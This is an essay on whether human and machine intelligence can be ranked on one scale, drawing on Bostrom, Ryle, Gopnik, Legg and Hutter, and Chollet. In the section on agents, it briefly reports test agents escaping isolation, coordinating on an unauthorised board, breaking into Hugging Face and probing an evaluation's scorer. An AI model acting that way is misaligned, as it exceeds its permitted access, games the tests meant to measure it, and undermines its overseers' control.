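# Can human and artificial intelligence be compared on a single scale?

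## The idea of machines catching up, and what a single scale requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things that otherwise take human thought. People often describe its progress as machines "catching up" with human intelligence, which suggests a graph with time on the horizontal axis and intelligence on the vertical axis. A flat line marks the human level, and a rising curve for machines crosses it on some date. Most of the disagreement about the phrase is about the vertical axis, which usually has a label but no numbers.

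The statistician I. J. Good gave an early account of machines overtaking people in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that such a machine could design still better machines, and so would leave human intelligence far behind. A machine that meets his definition has dominance over people, meaning that it is at least as good on each ability and better on at least one, so we can tell it is ahead without combining the abilities into one score. But the conclusion that human intelligence would be left "far behind" treats intelligence as a single quantity with distances along it.

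In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil put numbers on the scale, imagining future scientists "1,000 times more intelligent" than today's. For his hardware forecasts, he worked from an estimate of 10^16 calculations per second for one human brain and 10^26 for the human race, counted as ten billion brains. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he extrapolated the falling price of computing and found that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. The estimate for one brain covers only reproducing what the brain's regions do. Simulating the important detail in every neuron and connection would take about 10^19 calculations per second, which by Kurzweil's growth formula $1,000 would buy in 2031 or 2032. These are all forecasts of computing capacity, which Kurzweil knew was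 not the same as intelligence. He called it an enabling factor but not the sole determinant.

The graph appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its vertical axis is labeled "system capability". A horizontal line, the "human baseline", represents the effective intellectual capability of a representative adult with access to the information sources and technological aids of a developed country, fixed at its 2014 level. Bostrom drew a "civilization baseline" above it for the combined capability of all humanity, and a level he called strong superintelligence above that. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's page on the chapter, treats the curve's shape as an example and not a prediction, which seems right for an axis without units. Bostrom did not name a metric either. He wrote that the best AI of 2014 was far below the human baseline on "any reasonable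 metric" of general intellectual ability, so he did not need to choose one for that comparison, but the choice matters when reasonable metrics give different results.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call the assumption behind such graphs the linear model of intelligence. On this model, all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. They reject it, arguing that nobody can reduce so many abilities to one number without arbitrary choices. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of progress. A forecaster who expects exponential growth relies on the linear model as much as one who expects a slow climb, because unless intelligences can be ranked, the vertical axis measures nothing that could grow.

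Users of the model divide the line into stages. At the bottom is narrow AI, which does one task or a few. A chess program is the usual example. Ranking it below humans already takes a judgement, because it beats any human at chess but can do little else. The next stage is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks. Many writers build the human level into the definition. A Google DeepMind statement of 2025, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes AGI as "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", whereas the AI researcher Ben Goertzel does not tie the concept to human characteristics. The top stage is superintelligence. If the line exists, a machine that moves smoothly along it from below the human level to above must at some point equal a human overall, though perhaps with a very different mix of strengths. Bostrom allowed that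 a machine might skip the intermediate stages, but this still assumes that all the stages lie on one line.

### Three doubts about the picture

One objection to the graph is that the comparison makes no sense. On this view, calling a machine "more intelligent than a person" is a category error, like asking what Tuesday weighs. It applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing, so the claim is confused and not merely false, and no test result could support it or count against it.

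A milder objection accepts that humans and machines can be compared on one ability at a time but denies that there is an overall ranking. Good himself sometimes compared them this way. In a line quoted on organism.earth, he gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination. This is a short ability profile, a list of a person's or system's scores on separate abilities before anyone combines them. When each side leads on some ability, the profile alone is not enough to determine which is ahead overall.

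Someone can also accept that an overall comparison makes sense and doubt only that anyone can yet make it well. Researchers mostly compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, and a benchmark can be a poor sample of what it is supposed to measure. Bostrom raised this kind of doubt about his own model, in which the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power (the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). He called the formula "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance.

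People often conflate two objections: that comparing humans and AI at all is a category error, and that no single scale can rank them overall. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says there is no coherent way to put humans and AI on the same scale, which sounds like the first objection. It then adds "At least not if the scale has only one dimension", which leaves only the second. The post's evidence also supports only the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269, yet it could write Python code and speak dozens of languages. Faulting the model for missing the word count already compares it with a person who could meet it.

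One reader of the post reported that OpenAI's o3 got the 269 words right. That is a reason not to conclude much from any single failure, but it leaves open whether anyone can sum the successes and failures into one score. Another reader expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, and so thought a single variable would be good enough for the graph. The author thought one dimension would describe the trend badly even then. The five-year argument does show that a single line is harmless at the start and end of that change, when nearly every ability gives the same ranking, but people who talk about catching up mean the period in between.

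These doubts call for different answers. Better tests would remove much of the doubt about measurement, but they would not address the objection that the comparison is a category error. If a critic objects only to the overall ranking, better tests would provide a more accurate profile of abilities without producing a ranking.

### What kind of scale

What we can conclude from the graph depends on the type of scale its vertical axis uses. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew the standard distinctions in 1946. On an ordinal scale, only order has meaning. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not by how much. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water, and in Fahrenheit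 the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios have meaning too. Temperatures in kelvins and the runners' times in seconds are both on ratio scales.

If the axis is merely ordinal, any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as any other. For example, four AI systems released a year apart might score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Renumbering them 2, 4, 8 and 16 keeps the order but turns a straight line into an exponential curve. If the human level lay between the third system and the fourth, it still does. An ordering is therefore enough to tell whether machines have passed the human level. It is also enough to tell that each new system is nearer to that level than the last, provided the human level stays where it is (which is one thing Bostrom gained by fixing his at 2014). It is not enough to tell how fast the machines are approaching or how far they have to go.

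If human scores also rise, perhaps because people get better tools, the order of the scores is not enough to show that machines are catching up. Suppose machines go from 10 to 20 while people go from 30 to 38, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 18. Squaring all four scores preserves their order, but the gap then grows from 800 to 1,044. The claim that machines are catching up therefore requires at least an interval scale, on which the sizes of gaps can be compared.

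Bostrom used distances of this kind in another drawing, a line that runs from mouse through chimp and village idiot to Einstein, with AI heading past them all. The village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people place them at opposite ends of the scale only because they take a human point of view. This spacing is meaningful only if the sizes of differences in intelligence are meaningful. Bostrom attached one measurable claim to it, that building a machine with the general smartness of a village idiot will almost certainly take longer than then improving it beyond every human. Years of work are a good unit for measuring difficulty for engineers, but it would be surprising if equal years always produced equal gains in intelligence.

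Kurzweil's "1,000 times more intelligent" also requires the scale to have a true zero. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked whether a computer that can work out twice as many square roots as another in the same time is twice as smart, or smarter by some constant amount because it can predict the weather a certain number of days further ahead. The same pair of machines could suggest either a ratio or a difference. Another participant proposed counting economically useful products instead of measuring intelligence. Someone replied that professional sport has a large economic impact but is hardly a great intellectual achievement.

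Two things are comparable if someone can rank them in some stated respect, and commensurable if one unit measures both. Essays can be comparable without being commensurable, because an examiner can rank one above another without a unit of essay quality. Brains and computers can share units that are not units of intelligence. If Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is roughly right, they are commensurable in calculations per second. Bostrom gave other measures of this kind. Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, compared with about 2 billion for a microprocessor, and nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, compared with 300 million for light.

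### The steps in a claim of catching up

Someone who says that AI is catching up with human intelligence, and means everything the graph implies, needs six things.

1. A shared attribute. There has to be some one thing that people and machines both have, in differing amounts. A shared name does not guarantee it. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information, and Bostrom warned that it would be misleading to compare its size directly with a computer's RAM, although both go by the name of memory.

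2. A definition that fits any agent. If the definition mentions age or schooling, most machines fall outside it from the start. Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information, a wording that favours neither flesh nor silicon, at least on its face.

3. A fair test. Equal scores should indicate equal ability on both sides, and the conditions count. Bostrom's representative adult has technological aids to hand. A candidate in an examination hall usually does not.

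4. Abilities that vary together, or a defensible rule for combining them. If whoever is better at one thing is also better at the rest, a score on any of them gives the ranking. Otherwise someone has to choose weights. Bostrom imagined a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, thinks much faster than an adult and remembers better, but knows much less, and he suggested that "perhaps the net effect" is rough equality with a human in general problem-solving. That "perhaps" stands in for a weighing he did not carry out. Only a machine with dominance over people, like the one Good defined, would make the weighing unnecessary.

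5. A unit. Anyone who wants to say how large the gap is, or how quickly it is closing, has to have one. The bare claim that a machine has passed the human level can do without.

6. A finishing point. This is the rule by which an AI system counts as having reached human intelligence, and the writers above do not share one. Bostrom's mark is parity with a representative adult, and DeepMind's is most cognitive tasks. Kurzweil looked to the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person, and expected computers to pass it by the end of the 2020s. A machine could meet one of these standards years before it met another.

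## Whether comparing human and machine intelligence is a category error

The claim that machines are catching up with people makes sense only if there is some attribute that both have. Critics who call the comparison a category error deny that intelligence is such an attribute, or at least that today's machines are the kind of thing that could have any intelligence.

### What a category mistake is

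The philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the term "category mistake" in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks, "But where is the University?" The visitor thinks the university is another building he has yet to see, when it is the institution to which the buildings belong. Ryle mainly wanted to refute the idea, which he traced to Descartes, that the mind is an object made of an immaterial substance. According to Wikipedia's *Category mistake*, he argued that the mind is a collection of dispositions and capacities, and that it makes no sense to call such a collection a substance.

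Ryle's view of intelligence is a little awkward for people who use his term "category mistake" against machines. If "intelligent" describes how someone acts, rather than something hidden behind the action, then machines are not obviously excluded. But Ryle did not think performing well was enough. He noted that we don't call a well-regulated clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a trained seal intelligent for doing its tricks without a slip. He thought an intelligent performer must apply standards and not merely meet them, for instance by noticing and correcting lapses.

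Philosophers have found it hard to define a category mistake. Magidor (2025), in *Category Mistakes*, gives "The number two is blue" and "The theory of relativity is eating breakfast" as examples, and points out that they sound wrong in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5", which is just false. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences are false or have no truth value. Magidor has defended the view that they go wrong because a presupposition fails. "The number two is blue" presupposes that numbers are the sort of thing that has a colour. Similarly, "this program is more intelligent than that person" presupposes that both have some degree of intelligence, so a critic who calls the comparison a category mistake has to show that one of them does not.

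"Newborn babies play better chess than grandmasters" is false, but we know what would make it true. "Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo" may never be settled, but both men were creative and we know roughly what sort of evidence would count. "The number two is bluer than the number three" is different, because no research on numbers would bear on it. To most people, "this chatbot is smarter than my cousin" does not sound like the sentence about blue numbers. They understand it and argue about it. It could still contain a category mistake. The visitor in Ryle's example, who has seen the colleges and asks where the university is, thinks his question makes sense, and Ryle thought philosophers had missed their own mistake about the mind for some three centuries. But a critic who claims that the chatbot comparison hides a category mistake needs to argue for it.

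### Apples, oranges and Turing's substitute

You can compare apples and oranges by weight or sugar content, but you can't say which is "more" without specifying more of what. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls the respect in which someone compares two things the covering consideration, and argues that every comparison needs one, even when the speaker leaves it out. For example, the question "Which is better, the apple or the orange?" is incomplete without a purpose such as making juice.

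Chang also distinguishes two ways in which a comparison can fail. In the first, the covering consideration does not apply to one of the things. Nobody can rank a fried egg against the number nine for taste, for example, because the number has no taste. In the second, the consideration applies to both things, but they are hard to rank. Chang argues that some such pairs are "on a par", a relation distinct from being equal. A comparison can be a category error only if it fails in the first way.

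People and machines can be compared in some respects, such as how fast they multiply or how many languages they can translate, so comparing them is not always a category error. The objection must therefore be about comparing their intelligence in particular. This is hard to assess because people use the word "intelligence" inconsistently. It sometimes names a definite respect in which to compare them, but at other times each speaker has a different one in mind without saying which.

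In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, which is close to calling it a category error. He asked instead how well a machine could do in the game now called the Turing test, which is played through typed messages. In Chang's terms, he replaced a disputed covering consideration with one that applies to anything able to exchange text. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Usage does change in this way, as it did when "computer", once a job title, came to mean a machine.

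Turing replaced the original question, though, without proving that his substitute means the same thing. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes the current disagreement over the test. Some think that language models, programs that produce text after training on huge amounts of it, have passed and so show signs of thinking. Others agree that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and Turing's game gives these people no reason to change their minds.

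A functional definition goes further and equates intelligence with what a system can achieve. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence this way, as do the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define it as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." If a definition like this is right, the comparison makes sense for any system with goals. A critic can reject the definition, or accept it and deny that the machine has goals.

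### The library and its card catalogue

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued in a July 2022 *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), that "Intelligence and agency are the wrong categories" for understanding language models. In her view, asking whether a language model is intelligent is like asking whether the University of California's library is intelligent. She classed the models among what she calls cultural technologies, which are techniques for passing information from one group of people to another. Other examples are language itself, writing, print, libraries and internet search.

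In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop the idea by adding markets, bureaucracies and elections to the list. A price condenses a vast amount of detail about who makes what and who wants it. Much of that detail is lost, but buyers can act on the price alone. They argue that large models similarly condense a body of human writing and pictures too big for anyone to take in, and let users rework it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a cover letter is really dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants.

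Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and one of the four authors, makes the case more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He describes a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of symbols. Training adjusts the distribution until it resembles that of the training text. A prompt sets the start of a sequence, and the output is a sample of what would be likely to follow. The model treats similar contexts alike, which is why it can respond sensibly to a prompt that never occurred in the training text. On this account, a model told to be an agent produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, but does not become one. Shalizi denies that the models reason, plan, or have even the kind of goal a thermostat has. Worrying that they will grow into uncontrollable general intelligences makes about as much sense to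 him as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

This has the same form as Ryle's example. The chatbot's user mistakes an organised mass of other people's writing for another person, just as the visitor mistook an organisation for another building. It also suggests a reason to discount test scores. In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen told Gopnik that OpenAI's GPT-5 would beat him in an economics test. She asked him whether he or the Berkeley library knows more, and added that the legal code contains more law than any lawyer could know, yet nobody thinks of it as a lawyer.

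But a library can't take a test. Someone has to read the books to get an answer, and the result depends on how clever that reader is. Cowen's better point was that he can write an economics problem nobody has seen before, and the model will mostly beat human economists at it. Gopnik replied by asking whether the model had a novel insight about economics or was only using the apparatus that economists already have. That is a good question, but many intelligent economists would fail that standard in most weeks. She also said that we'll see what the outcomes are, which sensibly treats the question as open and empirical, but is an odd thing to say if the comparison is a category mistake.

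According to the John Templeton Foundation, which supported an event where Gopnik spoke, she would change her mind if a system could explore the external world by itself and change what it thought as a result, as a two-year-old does. Farrell and colleagues likewise see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have such abilities one day, since human brains have them. But if it were a category error to call any machine intelligent, as it is to call the number two blue, no new ability could change that. So the claim must be that large models, rather than machines in general, are the wrong kind of thing for intelligence, and whether a given system belongs with the card catalogues depends on facts about what it does. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) calls it a "category error" to think that large models are self-motivated agents in the making. Someone could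 agree with that and still compare a model's translations with a human translator's.

### Systems that act over many steps

Developers now often run a model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. Developers call this arrangement an agent, and the library analogy fits it much less well.

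In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the episode that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. To METR, the main purpose seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answer keys.

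Shalizi could answer that every one of those messages was a sample from a probability distribution. That may well be true, but describing the parts does not settle what the whole is doing, as an example in his own essay illustrates. In January 1956 the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written a theorem-proving program but were still waiting for their computer. They wrote the program's subroutines and the contents of its memory on cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, who carried out the instructions when called on. The group proved the theorems without any participant having to understand the proof. To make sense of what the 700 agents did, it helps to ask what they would need in order to find out about the scorer, which is a kind of question nobody has to ask about a card catalogue.

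Does the episode meet Gopnik's condition? Partly, I would guess most readers will say, and that seems about right.

The agents acted on computers outside their own and got information back, but a computer network is a much narrower world than a toddler's. One episode is also not enough to show a lasting change in the models' view of anything. The library analogy is still a good account of where a model's abilities come from, but a poor reason for refusing to compare what the finished system does with what a person does. Farrell and colleagues contrasted large models with "more agentive systems", a contrast that is harder to draw now that developers build agents out of large models.

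The philosopher Luciano Floridi makes a version of the charge that no break-in or test result could refute, including a machine's victory in Turing's game. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argued that AI can act successfully towards a goal without being intelligent. He therefore accepts that AI has agency, which Gopnik and Shalizi deny, but denies that it has intelligence. A functionalist defines intelligence as successful action across a wide enough range of goals, so the two could agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. Their disagreement is only about a word unless Floridi's side can name something that intelligence adds to success.

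### Whether human intelligence belongs to individuals

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), a linguist and a biologist at the University of Western Australia, argue that the usual tests misrepresent human intelligence. These tests compare a machine with one person writing an essay or taking an exam, but human intelligence, they say, is social, embodied and collective. Scientists rely on shared methods and peer review, and everyone relies on a language that other people refined over thousands of years. Groups can outperform their most capable members when the members have different perspectives and communicate well. Infants learn through touch, movement and shared attention, and their later abstract reasoning builds on this. AI systems, on their account, process information in isolation and have no such grounding.

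Crediting one genius with the work of a whole culture is somewhat like the mistake Ryle's visitor made. But a researcher can avoid it by comparing an AI system with a team, or with everyone, as Bostrom did with his civilization baseline. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger also treat dependence on others as a strength in people and a defect in machines. They say that no scientist, engineer or artist works alone, then call AI derivative because it depends on human input. The claim about isolation is empirical, and the 1,200 agents and their message board are evidence against it, at least for coordination. That evidence doesn't cover forming social bonds or reasoning together about morals.

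Whether bodies matter to intelligence is a real disagreement with Turing, who had his players type so that the judge would not see them. On a functional definition, a body counts to the extent that it helps its owner achieve things. A system that cannot cope in a kitchen scores low on kitchen tasks, but it can still be compared with people. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger call talk of AI surpassing human intelligence more hype than insight "until machines can participate" in collective, embodied and ethical thinking. Their "until" makes this a claim about what machines cannot yet do, whereas a category error would remain however much machines improved.

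### Whether ants and people solve the same problem

All these critics allow that a different machine might qualify. A more radical view rules out the comparison even then. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this view intelligence pluralism and contrast it with intelligence realism. Realists hold that a single computational process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many such processes with no common measure, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that comparing the intelligence of different systems is therefore impossible or meaningless. Oldenburg and colleagues treat the two views as ends of a spectrum and do not try to settle which is correct.

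The pluralists' main example is the desert ant, which lives on ground with few features and finds its way home by tracking how far it has gone and in which directions. This method would work terribly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal would do better to steer by landmarks. Because each method is best in its own environment, pluralists conclude either that no universal optimum exists or that what is optimal depends on the context.

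Realists reply that this confuses the problem with the way of solving it. Ants and people navigate differently, but both have the problem of planning a path under uncertainty, and both solve it approximately. Pluralists answer that the ant has no such problem, and that the problem only appears to be shared because scientists describe the ant's behavior in terms of human goals. In their view, an agent and its environment together define a problem, so different agents in different environments have different problems. A fair comparison would have to judge each agent by its own problem in its own environment, but then, as Oldenburg and colleagues write, "we compare it to itself".

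The pluralist answer gains some plausibility from using a different kind of ant from the one in the example. Its ants merely follow chemical gradients, which can pass for blind reaction. The desert ants in the example measure distance and direction and combine them to get back to their nest. It is much harder to describe this behavior without mentioning the problem the ants are solving.

More importantly, a comparison of performance needs only an outcome that both sides can reach, even if they don't share a problem in the pluralist's sense. An experimenter could release an ant and a blindfolded hiker fifty metres from their starting points and measure how close each gets to home. The pluralist can fairly object that the experimenter chose the measure, and that a different choice might have favoured the other side. But that objection is weaker when people build a machine to do their own tasks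 than when we compare animals that evolved for different lives. The tax office, for example, applies the same rules to a tax return whether an accountant or a program fills it in.

Oldenburg and colleagues apply the point to machines, using arithmetic as an example. When a language model produces the right sum, pluralists ask whether it is doing arithmetic or producing text that we label as arithmetic because the answers agree. This makes no difference to someone who only wants the answers to sums already checked, but it does matter for the next sum. If a person can multiply three-digit numbers, we have a good idea of what else they can do, but we may not if a system gets its answers in another way. Pluralism is therefore a good reason to be cautious about generalising from scores, but that is a weaker claim than saying the comparison is meaningless.

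Pluralism also has a drawback, as Oldenburg and colleagues admit. If intelligence is whatever cognitive strategy lets a creature succeed in its own environment, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They accept that it may become "analytically vacuous" and suggest that pluralists look at other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents, how efficient it is in its environment and how innovative it is compared with other agents. They limit these properties to a specific set of species. But danger and innovativeness are covering considerations too, so someone who ranks systems by them is still comparing the systems, only without using the word "intelligence".

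Realism does not by itself imply the linear model of intelligence either. Oldenburg and colleagues note that even if there is one optimal way of turning computing resources into performance, as realists believe, systems need not all fall on a line, because different systems might be optimal under different limits on time or memory.

### Understanding, experience and performance

The strength of the category-error objection depends on what the speaker means by intelligence. If intelligence means understanding, the best-known argument is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook for matching symbols to write answers so good that Chinese speakers outside think they came from a native speaker. Searle argued that the person understands no Chinese, and that a computer following such rules would understand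 none either. Critics reply that the understanding might belong to the whole system of person and rulebook. If Searle is right, a machine can give good answers without understanding them, so test scores cannot show that machines are catching up with humans in understanding.

Or suppose that intelligence requires lived experience. A system without any experience would then have no degree of intelligence to rank against a person's. But to show that the comparison is a category error, the critic still has to show that machines are incapable of experience by their nature, and not just that present ones lack it. A person under anaesthetic has no experiences for an hour or two, yet it still makes sense to ask whether the patient is awake. The fact that a language model learned from text, and not from a childhood, is evidence about what it lacks, but it doesn't show that comparing it with a person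 makes no sense.

If intelligence means performance on tasks, neither argument counts against the comparison. Searle's story even depends on it, because the people outside must judge the answers to be as good as a native speaker's. Confusion starts when someone changes the meaning of intelligence partway through an argument. For example, a forecaster may measure exam results and conclude that machines will soon understand everything better than we do, or a critic may observe that machines have no bodies or friends and conclude that they will not outdo us at work. Neither conclusion follows, because a machine could be better than people at most paid jobs without having an inner life, or could have a rich inner life and still be useless.

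Ryle's clock and seal suggest a meaning of intelligence that requires more than a good score but doesn't require conscious experience. He asked whether the performer notices mistakes, corrects them and learns from examples. Gopnik similarly wants a system that explores and then changes what it thinks. A researcher can test for this without deciding whether the machine is conscious, for example by changing the rules of a task halfway through and measuring how long a person and a machine each take to notice.

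## Measures of intelligence defined for any agent

Psychologists designed IQ tests for people, and a machine could do well on one without being much use for anything else. Legg and Hutter (2007) explained in *Universal Intelligence* that an IQ test works only if the test taker is more than a collection of tricks for answering IQ questions. That is a safe assumption about a person, or even an ape, but a programmer could write such a collection of tricks. Adding more kinds of question would help, but then someone has to decide which kinds to add.

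Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that does not mention people. They identified what ten definitions by psychologists had in common, summarized it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

### Universal intelligence

In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, but a good player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Chess and arithmetic exams fit the same format, and the agent can be a program or a person pressing keys.

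The agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, so its goal in a given environment is whatever that environment rewards. Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in any one environment never exceed 1. This keeps the total finite and means they don't have to choose how much less a late reward should count than an early one.

To get an overall score, they combine the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more. The complexity of an environment, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it (computer scientists call this its Kolmogorov complexity). A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print zeros in a loop, whereas a long record of coin tosses almost never has a description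 much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of K halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

Legg and Hutter's weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A polynomial can also fit these four numbers and continue with 58, but examiners would mark 58 wrong. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will on average receive more reward than one that expects complicated ones.

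The formula ranks some agents as most people would. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of its past actions and the rewards that followed. The learning program scores a little in a huge number of environments, while Deep Blue scores only in chess, which has a tiny weight. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, scores highest. It picks the best possible action given all the environments it might be in.

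Legg and Hutter were less sure where people would rank. They suggested that a person's universal intelligence might not be very high compared with that of some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input. Nobody can calculate the true figure, since no program can compute K for every environment. Even after finding a short description of an environment, we can't in general rule out a shorter one.

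### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the formula has to specify a reference machine, an idealised computer for which the programs are written. A toy example with two agents and two environments shows how much the choice of machine can affect the result.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
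|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3625 | 0.5125 |

Agent A scores higher than agent B only when the first environment has more than 1.75 times the weight of the second. If the first environment has a one-bit description and the second a three-bit one, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so A scores higher. If a different reference machine swaps the two lengths, B scores higher, although neither agent has changed its behaviour.

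A theorem limits how much the choice of machine can change K. Any general-purpose computer can run programs written for another if it first loads a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to any K. This addition hardly matters for very long descriptions. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a translator of only 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10^30. Changing each description by two bits was enough to swap the order of A and B.

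Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed that any program that could serve as an agent, even one that always presses the same button, scores as close to the maximum as you like on some reference machine. On such a machine, by far the simplest environment is one that gives high rewards as long as the agent behaves exactly as the program would, and permanently stops giving rewards the first time it does anything else.

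They also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment rewards what the first does at that point and punishes what the second does. So no machine can have the dominance over people that Good imagined if the comparison includes every environment a computer could simulate.

Nobody would choose such a perverse machine in practice, and Legg and Hutter proposed allowing only simple ones. The ranking of the simple agents they discussed changed little with natural choices of machine, and they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor. This reply is reasonable but needs an account of which machines are natural. They cited one attempt to identify the simplest machine and conceded that nobody had found an elegant solution. The agents they compared were also fairly easy to rank, since each new one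 generalised the last. A person and a language model are more like A and B, because each is much better than the other at something.

### No free lunch

Another objection comes from the "no free lunch" theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, no problem-solving method does better on average than any other. For example, if every number were equally likely to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, then 10 would be no better a guess than 58. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

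Legg and Hutter answered, correctly, that the theorem assumes equal weights and theirs are unequal. But this also means that any average advantage one agent has over another comes from the weights, so weighting by simplicity needs a strong justification. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula.

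The best defence of the razor is probably that the world has turned out to be fairly regular, and agents that expect regularity do well in it. That is a good reason to prefer simplicity weights to equal weights, but a much weaker reason to prefer one reference machine to another, because which things count as simpler depends on the machine.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), objected to measuring intelligence by skill. With enough training data or hand-written rules, a developer can make a system reach almost any level of skill at a particular task, so skill at one task is little indication of how well the system will perform on another. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. It depends on how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks, given its starting knowledge, the experience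 it needed, and how much the tasks differ from what it had already seen.

Suppose a person and an AI model both learn a new board game. The model beats a standard opponent 70% of the time after 10,000 practice games, and the person does so 60% of the time after 20 games. The model plays better, but the person almost certainly scores higher on Chollet's measure, because they became nearly as good with a five-hundredth of the practice. The model would score even lower on that measure if it had also read thousands of pages about similar games during its training.

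Universal intelligence also favours fast learners, since an agent that takes a long time to work out an environment misses rewards on the way. But it gives an agent whose designers built in the answer the same credit as one that worked it out. Legg and Hutter also refused to count how efficiently an agent uses computing power. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

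Chollet's definition requires an account of what each side started with, which is hard to draw up fairly. A language model's training on text could count as experience or as prior knowledge. A person has had a childhood and inherits a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If evolution counts as experience, the person's lead at the board game shrinks and may disappear. Which account is right depends on the purpose. An employer deciding whether to train a person or a model for a new job has no reason to count evolution against the person or prior training against the model, since the employer doesn't have to provide either.

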